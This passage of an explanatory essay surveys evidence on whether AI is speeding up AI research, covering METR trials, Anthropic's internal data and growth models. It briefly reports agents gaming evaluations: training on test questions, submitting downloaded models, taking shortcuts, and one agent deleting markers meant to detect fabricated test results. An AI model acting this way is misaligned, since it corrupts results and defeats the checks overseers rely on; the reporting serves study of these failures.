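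In April 2026, METR classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. The ideas behind these four records were fairly shallow, such as using the chip's memory more efficiently. However, one agent noticed that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months.

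Four records are too few to show that agents are less inventive than people. About a third of the records since January 2025 introduced an original idea. If agents were just as inventive, four records would still all lack an original idea about a fifth of the time. The contest also doesn't track how many failed attempts the agents made, how much compute they used or how closely people guided them.

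METR then ran its own agents on the speedrun, starting from a record set in March 2026. In July 2026, METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and agents would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people for the same money only when the budget is below this horizon. Two regular contestants told METR that making training 1% faster took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,400.

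GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had an expenditure horizon of zero. Their apparent gains turned out to be random variation in training times when METR reran their programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and the highest expenditure horizon was about $3,000. At the human rate, that buys an improvement of a little over 1%. The models' returns then fell faster than people's, as in RE-Bench and in the comparison of AI research to picking apples.

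Newer agents do better. Prime Intellect set agents a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record was 2,600. GPT-5.5, one of the best agents in METR's July test, came only eighteenth, closing 8% of the gap between those figures, while the agent just above it closed 28%. In September 2026, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well on a speedrun with a limited budget. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

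If agents were already transforming this kind of work, records in public contests should be falling faster. In August 2026, METR examined published discoveries and found that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematics had accelerated somewhat, but it found no dramatic change in optimisation. AI companies may be keeping their best optimisations secret, so this evidence applies only to public research.

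### Does AI make skilled people faster?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that bears on whether an agent that can't finish a project alone could still save a researcher a lot of time. Sixteen experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

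METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results the following February. METR found that the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, while new participants took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

The true speedup was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

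Suppose a programmer has five tasks like that, and another five that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI. AI reduces the total time for all ten tasks by 63%. If the programmer submits only the second five to the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

METR therefore thinks its result is probably a lower bound. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made participants choosier. Some of them worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded times were unreliable. The first trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, but neither trial is a good measure of what late-2026 models can do.

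*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later METR pilot in which everyone worked with AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

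This pilot is close to the trial needed to measure how much a gain in capability speeds up research. The threshold is 15% more research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a 1.8-fold gain would be enough if the two models were about four points apart, but too little if they were further apart. But the pilot used a single task with a clear score, and it counted people's working time, not the time they spent waiting for the computer. The effect on a whole research project would probably be smaller.

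Faster work is also less valuable if someone has to redo it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real projects, a solution counts as correct if it passes automated tests. In March 2026, METR found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI agents' passing solutions. A score of 80% might therefore mean that only about 40% of the solutions were usable without changes. Human feedback could probably fix some of the others, but giving it takes up time that AI was supposed to save.

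### Systems that improve AI directly

In some experiments, an AI system has directly improved AI. The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power. It also found a 23% speedup for one of the basic calculations used to train Google's Gemini models. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because the calculation was a small part of training. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, so this was a case of AI speeding up the training of its successors. But if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress.

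PostTrainBench, a benchmark from early 2026, gives agents a larger share of the work. Each agent receives a small language model that has learned only to predict text, and has ten hours on one chip to turn it into a useful assistant. The best agent's models scored 23% on average across several tests, compared with 51% for the versions released by the models' developers, who had far more time and compute. In one case, an agent's model beat the developer's version at the narrow skill of using software tools correctly. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded.

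In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 studied how a strong model can learn from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 100% if it did as well as it would when trained on correct answers. Human researchers had reached 23% after a week. The copies of Claude reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

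The agents' best method worked almost as well on new mathematics problems but only about half as well on new programming problems. It brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. The agents had also looked for ways around the problem, such as ignoring the teacher and choosing the most common answer. People had chosen the problem and how to score it, and they had to catch these shortcuts.

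The AI Scientist, a system developed by the company Sakana AI and university researchers, carries out the whole research process from idea to finished paper. Nature published an account of it in March 2026. In 2025, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. This was a low bar, since the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. Still, the system produced the paper's idea, experiments and text, and the models available now are far more capable than the ones it used.

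### Choosing problems and judging results

Most of these experiments begin with a problem and a way of scoring the answer, both of which researchers normally have to find for themselves. Kinniment and colleagues therefore included some tasks that depend on judgement, and found that models were improving at them too, but from a lower level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

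Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar result in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they compared AI-designed studies with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had but mostly failed to choose better questions. AI researchers can test ideas much faster than political scientists can, so models may more easily learn which questions are worth asking in AI research.

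In the summer 2026 experiment that Salvaggio cites, agents wrote two complete research papers, and the experts who read them rejected both. The agents had misjudged what was worth publishing, kept going down dead ends and lost sight of their instructions. These failures would hardly matter on a task with an automatic score, because the agent could see its score falling and try something else.

AI models show some of the same weaknesses in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that, for this reason, benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research.

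AI research could speed up before this gap closes completely, because one person with good judgement could choose problems for many agents until those decisions became the bottleneck.

### Does one gain make the next easier?

A few small experiments test whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia described in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It can change the tools and instructions around its language model, but not the model itself.

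In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, shows it a record of its failures and has it write a change to its own code. If the new version can still write code, it goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench problems had risen from 20% to 50%.

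The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than the improved ones, made all the changes. This version reached 39%, 11 percentage points less than the main version, which suggests that some of the earlier gains helped produce later ones.

Such gains should level off once the tools let the model use all its ability, as Ord expects of improvements that leave the model unchanged. Within months, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81% on the full set of SWE-bench Verified problems, so a new model had brought a larger gain than 80 rounds of self-editing. The score can also rise without real improvement. When the researchers asked the system to stop making up test results, one agent removed the markers they used to detect made-up results.

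Nearly all controlled tests measure how much research labour more capable AI supplies, which is only the first step in the process by which AI would improve itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of compute could still weaken the next step. Better data might not end the dispute. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that experts who expect acceleration and those who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so both can often explain the same result.

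A larger version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison would test the self-improvement loop more directly. One group of agents would train a small language model, then use the improved model to train the next. Another group would keep the original model throughout. If the first group pulled further ahead in every round, the gains would be compounding. If its lead stopped growing, the agents would have run out of easy improvements.

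## What records from AI companies show

A company that uses AI to build AI can observe the whole process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish, whereas controlled tests give an AI system one task at a time. But the companies choose what to measure and publish, and so far METR has examined only Anthropic's records in enough depth to estimate how much the company's research has sped up.

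### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, tracks how much code the company's staff merge, or add to its shared programs after review. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer.

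Anthropic reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the company's merged code. Tom's Hardware gives two of Anthropic's other measurements and notes that the company published them days after it filed to go public. In September, Anthropic added a figure for how closely people supervise the work.

| Anthropic's measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the hardest, least specified coding tasks | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
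| Speedup when a model rewrites a test program for training | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |
| Work completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The last row is the most relevant to full automation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation. He predicts that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But a share that rises quickly from 1% to 26% can then grow more slowly if the remaining work depends on judgement.

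OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, includes a chart of how much the company's researchers spend on running AI. According to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, daily spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled to $7,500 between 10 July and 15 August. Over 250 working days, that would be almost $1.9 million. dprkay suspects that the real cost to OpenAI is about a tenth of this, which would still leave room for only a few more doublings. The chart is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers value these tools, but it doesn't measure their research output.

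### From more code to more research

Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out how large the real gain might be. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that new code is as useful per line as old code. A standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work, called Cobb-Douglas, then gives

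U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding, and U is the uplift. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. AI would be as useful as making every researcher 2.8 times as fast at everything.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning. Kwa tried other assumptions, and the answer hardly moved:

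- If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code in the time left, they must code about 23 times as fast. They spend the hours they save on other work, and the uplift is 2.75.
- If extra code is a good substitute, researchers spend more than 80% of their time coding. They then need to code only about five times as fast, and the uplift is 2.9.

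Kwa could also rule out the extreme case in which every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, even instant coding would only free enough time to double the other work, so nobody would have a reason to write more than twice as much code.

The weak point is the assumption that the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's first trial with programmers, those who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. People also use AI to build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, and Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. He allows for some of this and estimates an uplift of about 2.5.

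Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but he objects to relying so heavily on one measure. He suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff produce only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush's assumptions seem as reasonable as Kwa's, and only Anthropic has the data to choose between them.

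Research also depends on computing power, which limits how much faster researchers can speed it up. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.5. Applying both of Kwa's formulas to Anthropic's earlier quarters gives a rough estimate of how much AI coding could have helped in each.

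| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Uplift | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 times |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.6 times |
| Q2 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 times |

These figures are too high if AI-written code is wordier or less useful, and too low if AI also helps with thinking, reading and planning.

### What people say about their own productivity

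A simpler way to measure uplift is to ask people, but their answers depend on what they are asked. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers, academics and founders. They said AI made them three times as fast at their tasks. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The gap makes sense if people use AI for extra jobs that would have taken days by hand but add little value.

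Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew that programmers had misjudged their speed in its earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

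Anthropic's staff reported larger gains, with a median productivity gain of 4 times in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, if taken literally, this figure would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could fit four hours of work into each hour. Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful. By October, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12 times in informal emoji polls on Slack.

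Anthropic had also used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support this, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work involved.

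In its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic added there that exceeding 2 was plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

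### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research at a leading developer. METR could compare the two versions because it was already working inside Anthropic.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

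METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but it didn't ask to try those models itself. It couldn't search the company's systems freely, and Anthropic refused some of its requests for data. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safe. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

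### Two years of progress in one

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It placed unreleased and public models on the same timeline, dating each model by when most employees could first use it. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

Scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

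When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They also drew on evidence that METR could not publish, so their estimate isn't just the 1.9 figure rounded up. It is weak evidence about open-ended work, where results are harder to score.

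### How much of it AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, for example, AI would have added 0.8 and everything else 0.2. METR called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

AI could have sped up progress by making experiments quicker to program. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. A third favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic removed that cause from the published text.

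METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the apparent speedup in late 2025. Anthropic's code history supports this. Its staff merged 2.5 times as much code in the last quarter of 2025 as before, which by Kwa's formulas would make research only about 1.3 times as fast. If the pace really doubled in October 2025, something else must have contributed.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but training is only part of what a laboratory uses compute for. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule, tripling research labour alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both labour and experimental compute makes it three times as fast. Tadepalli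 calculates that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

It is partly a matter of definition whether to credit AI for compute that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers faster. The distinction matters for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because a laboratory whose compute had stopped growing could not repeat that part of the gain.

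In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan says outsiders have usually overestimated its training compute. If their estimates were further off for recent models than for older ones, they have also underestimated how fast algorithms are improving. Correcting this would raise their estimates of r, the returns to research effort, and a higher r makes an explosion more likely.

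But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, since a laboratory can train its final models with little compute because it has already used a lot to find better methods. They support the idea that software can drive rapid progress, but not that it could do so without more and more computers for experiments.

### Bottlenecks and redactions

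A feedback loop could double the pace of research and then stall, so METR looked for anything that might soon hold Anthropic back. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson sees this as evidence against the view that much algorithmic progress depends on ever larger training runs. He also thinks a doubled pace, if it came mainly from faster researchers, rules out the strongest claims that a compute shortage would cancel the gains from extra labour.

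Outside readers cannot check METR's analysis of the bottlenecks because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic also removed estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements from training and forecasts for future models. METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. This reason is believable, and it would apply most strongly to the evidence that readers most need.

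METR kept the right to say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. It also admits that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. The public can read the judgement of a well-informed team that the company did not pay, but can test only the part that rests on benchmark scores. METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

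According to one unredacted finding, models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". The AI that METR studied in October 2026 mostly helped people do research.

### A one-time gain

The faster progress might come from a single improvement that Anthropic can't repeat. The simplest candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, which scored far above its predecessors. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this model may have used more compute than the trend predicted, in which case progress could slow down again.

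Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace of improvement before and after it. The unreleased models fit this pattern much less well, because they kept improving quickly after the jump. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a faster pace afterward. This matched the data quite well, with later progress 1.63 times as fast as before. In a version that allowed ten weeks for the new model to affect research, the later pace was 1.69 times the old one. In both versions, Anthropic is still speeding up, but by less than METR's central estimate.

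The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist makes a stronger case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index also became about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training models to reason at length before answering. Agents were then too weak to be credited with the change. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

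This explanation fits the timing well and accounts for the part of the acceleration that METR doesn't attribute to AI. If it is right, Anthropic's progress will now continue at a steady, faster pace, as OpenAI's did. It doesn't explain why METR, having seen the redacted evidence, thought that AI was causing most of the acceleration by October. But someone who hasn't seen that evidence has no strong reason to reject the explanation.

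Davidson points out that the faster progress still needs an explanation if AI added less research labour than METR thinks. In that case, each unit of research must have produced more improvement than expected, which would strengthen a different part of the feedback loop, the step from research effort to better models.

Another possibility is that Anthropic has improved more at benchmarks than at everything else. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that the company may optimise more for its internal tests, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. However, nostalgebraist finds the same change of pace in Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic's choice of tests can't be the whole explanation. Both indexes still consist of tasks that can be scored, and Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's models are now close to the maximum on a growing number of them.

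### Superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws the most dramatic conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. She first works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become:

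1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
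3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that researchers need to be about 10 times as fast as they would be without AI.

In her comparison, each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Kurzweil's scientists are similar but a hundred times faster. She notes that Anthropic's staff gave a similar multiple, 12, in their Slack polls.

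The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people in its survey gave much higher figures for speed than for value. Cotra also assumed that AI caused the doubling, so the calculation can't confirm that it did. If Kaplan is right that algorithms have dominated progress, they would need to improve only a little more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. The uplift required in the second step would then be closer to 4 than to 9.

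The forecast of superintelligence depends on whether the pace of progress keeps rising. If each block of two years' worth of progress doubled the pace, as in Solomonoff's series, the next block would take six months and the whole series would end within a year. If each block raised the pace by a fifth, the series would take five years. If the pace stopped rising, progress would continue at twice the old rate.

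Cotra's own figures are a reason to expect less than a doubling each time. If researchers had to become ten times as fast to double the pace once, the feedback is fairly weak. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year on AECI, so a tenfold increase in researchers' speed over that year is a gain of about 8% per point. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar 9% on Epoch AI's comparable index, and they think the loop would sustain itself only at 15%.

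Still, Cotra has good reason to take the possibility seriously. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it defines as twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much. In November 2026, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Forecasters had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

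### A doubled pace and a rising pace

If the pace doubles once and then holds steady, the line on an index like AECI becomes steeper but stays straight. Runaway change requires the pace to keep rising, which would bend the line upwards.

METR's data reasonably support the first claim, but they aren't yet enough to test the second, because a year of fast progress looks much the same whether the pace is steady or still climbing. METR's line rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards. The table compares a steady 29 points a year with an invented case in which the pace climbs evenly from 15 points a year in October 2025 to 43 in October 2026, and keeps climbing after that.

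| Date | Points gained at a steady 29 a year | Points gained at a rising pace |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 14.5 | 11 |
| October 2026 | 29 | 29 |
| April 2027 | 43.5 | 54 |
| October 2027 | 58 | 86 |

The two paths are never more than 3.5 points apart during the year that METR studied, which is about six weeks of progress at the new pace. With only a few models and wide uncertainty about each score, nobody could reliably tell the paths apart. dprkay suspects that progress was closer to the rising path, with a pace of about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and 2 times only recently. The growth in Anthropic's AI-written code also supports the rising path. But if nostalgebraist is right, the steady path will continue.

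By April 2027 the paths would be more than ten points apart. The comparison will work only if the index includes new tasks hard enough for the latest models, and if Anthropic keeps sharing the scores of models it hasn't released.

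## Whether faster AI research would transform the rest of the world

METR's evidence for a doubled pace at Anthropic comes mostly from tasks with clear scores. A singularity in Kurzweil's sense would also have to transform medicine, industry, government and ordinary life, where results arrive more slowly and are harder to judge. AI research could keep accelerating for years without transforming them.

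### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues explain how this could happen by distinguishing narrow capabilities from broad ones. Narrow capabilities help AI systems improve algorithms, for example by making a training program run faster. Broad capabilities raise economic output, for example by running a supply chain or treating patients. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so a laboratory could close the self-improvement loop with systems that are excellent at optimising code but of little use in a hospital.

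Progress in algorithms accelerates if the total feedback is above 1. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the model requires

F + s > 1

where F is the total feedback on algorithms and s describes the link from better algorithms to broad capabilities. It is the percentage by which that link strengthens when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and it is negative if the link weakens. Suppose F is 1.2 and s is −0.3. By the time algorithms are a thousand times as efficient, they are improving about four times as fast as at the start, but each further 1% adds only an eighth as much to broad capabilities. Those capabilities are then growing at half their original rate, in the middle of a runaway in AI research.

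A lack of data could weaken the link between faster AI research and progress in other fields. Chan and colleagues point out that advances in biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive than test results in AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely to be in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. But they also say that an AI system used only to improve benchmark scores might discover a method of learning from very few examples while on the job, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Nobody has measured s, and the division between the two kinds of ability is a simplification, since mathematics and programming matter both to AI research and to the economy.

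### The work that is hardest to automate

Even very broad AI might leave some work to people. In their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined how that would affect growth. In their model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the economy can't make up for a shortage of one by doing more of another.

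In the strictest version, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If half of all work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the people who did the automated half can move to the other half. That half then has twice as many workers, so output doubles. Output can then rise further only if AI takes over more of the work.

| Share of work that becomes instantaneous | Highest possible output, compared with today |
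|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit from human labour |

Automating the last few percent of human work would raise output far more than automating the first half. Output would double each time AI took over half of the remaining human work, so the economy's growth rate depends on how quickly that happens. Output now doubles roughly every 20 years, but it would double every two years if AI took over half of the remaining work that often.

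Aghion and his co-authors found a similar pattern in their fuller model, where automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks can produce steady growth. This might explain why two centuries of automation, from looms to computers, haven't sharply raised growth rates. But if machines can do every task, including research, some versions of the model reach infinite output in a finite time.

Real economies are more flexible than the fixed-proportions example because people buy more of what becomes cheap, but only up to a point. Around 1900, roughly four in ten American workers farmed, and now fewer than one in fifty do. Food is now such a small part of the economy that doubling farm productivity again would barely change total output. The same could happen to software or legal advice.

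Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the case for explosive growth, meaning growth about ten times as fast as usual, or roughly 30% a year, in their 2023 review *Explosive growth from AI automation*. At that rate, the economy would be nearly 14 times as large after a decade, compared with 1.3 times at 3% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument is that twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce about twice as much, so if the larger workforce also makes more discoveries, output more than doubles. This is Kremer's loop between population and ideas, but with AI workers, whose number can grow much faster than the number of people. They added that output would jump during automation. They considered nine objections and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They were least sure about regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation. They concluded that explosive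 growth was plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

These two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can replace people across nearly the whole economy. The table even allows for explosive growth without full automation. If AI took over 90% of work within ten years, a tenfold rise in output would mean growth of about 26% a year. But the table leaves out the cost of the machines, and much of that 90% is physical work that would require building robots first.

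### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI could take over work anywhere near that fast. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict effects on the scale of electricity or the internet, spread over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the other two.

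Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known example of slow adoption is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption wherever mistakes can kill people. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to gather experience on a small scale before they were allowed to expand. The two researchers think slow adoption leaves time to keep AI under control with audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

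*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the writer Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argued that people had taken up chatbots much faster than earlier technologies, and that even doctors and lawyers were using them without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. An AI company also doesn't need to wait for customers before using AI in its own research, as the records from Anthropic and OpenAI show. The comparison with motors has a weakness too, because a motor couldn't redesign the factory, whereas sufficiently capable AI could plan the reorganisation itself or run a new company that competed with the slow ones.

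In November 2025, people from both camps wrote an article for the magazine Asterisk listing points they agreed on. They accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could match people in every area, and that AI this capable would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. So Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that every AI, however capable, would spread as slowly as electricity did. Much of the disagreement is about how soon such AI will exist and how much real-world experience it will need first.

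### Mathematics and business in 2026

Events in 2026 partly support each side. In mathematics, progress has become much faster. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

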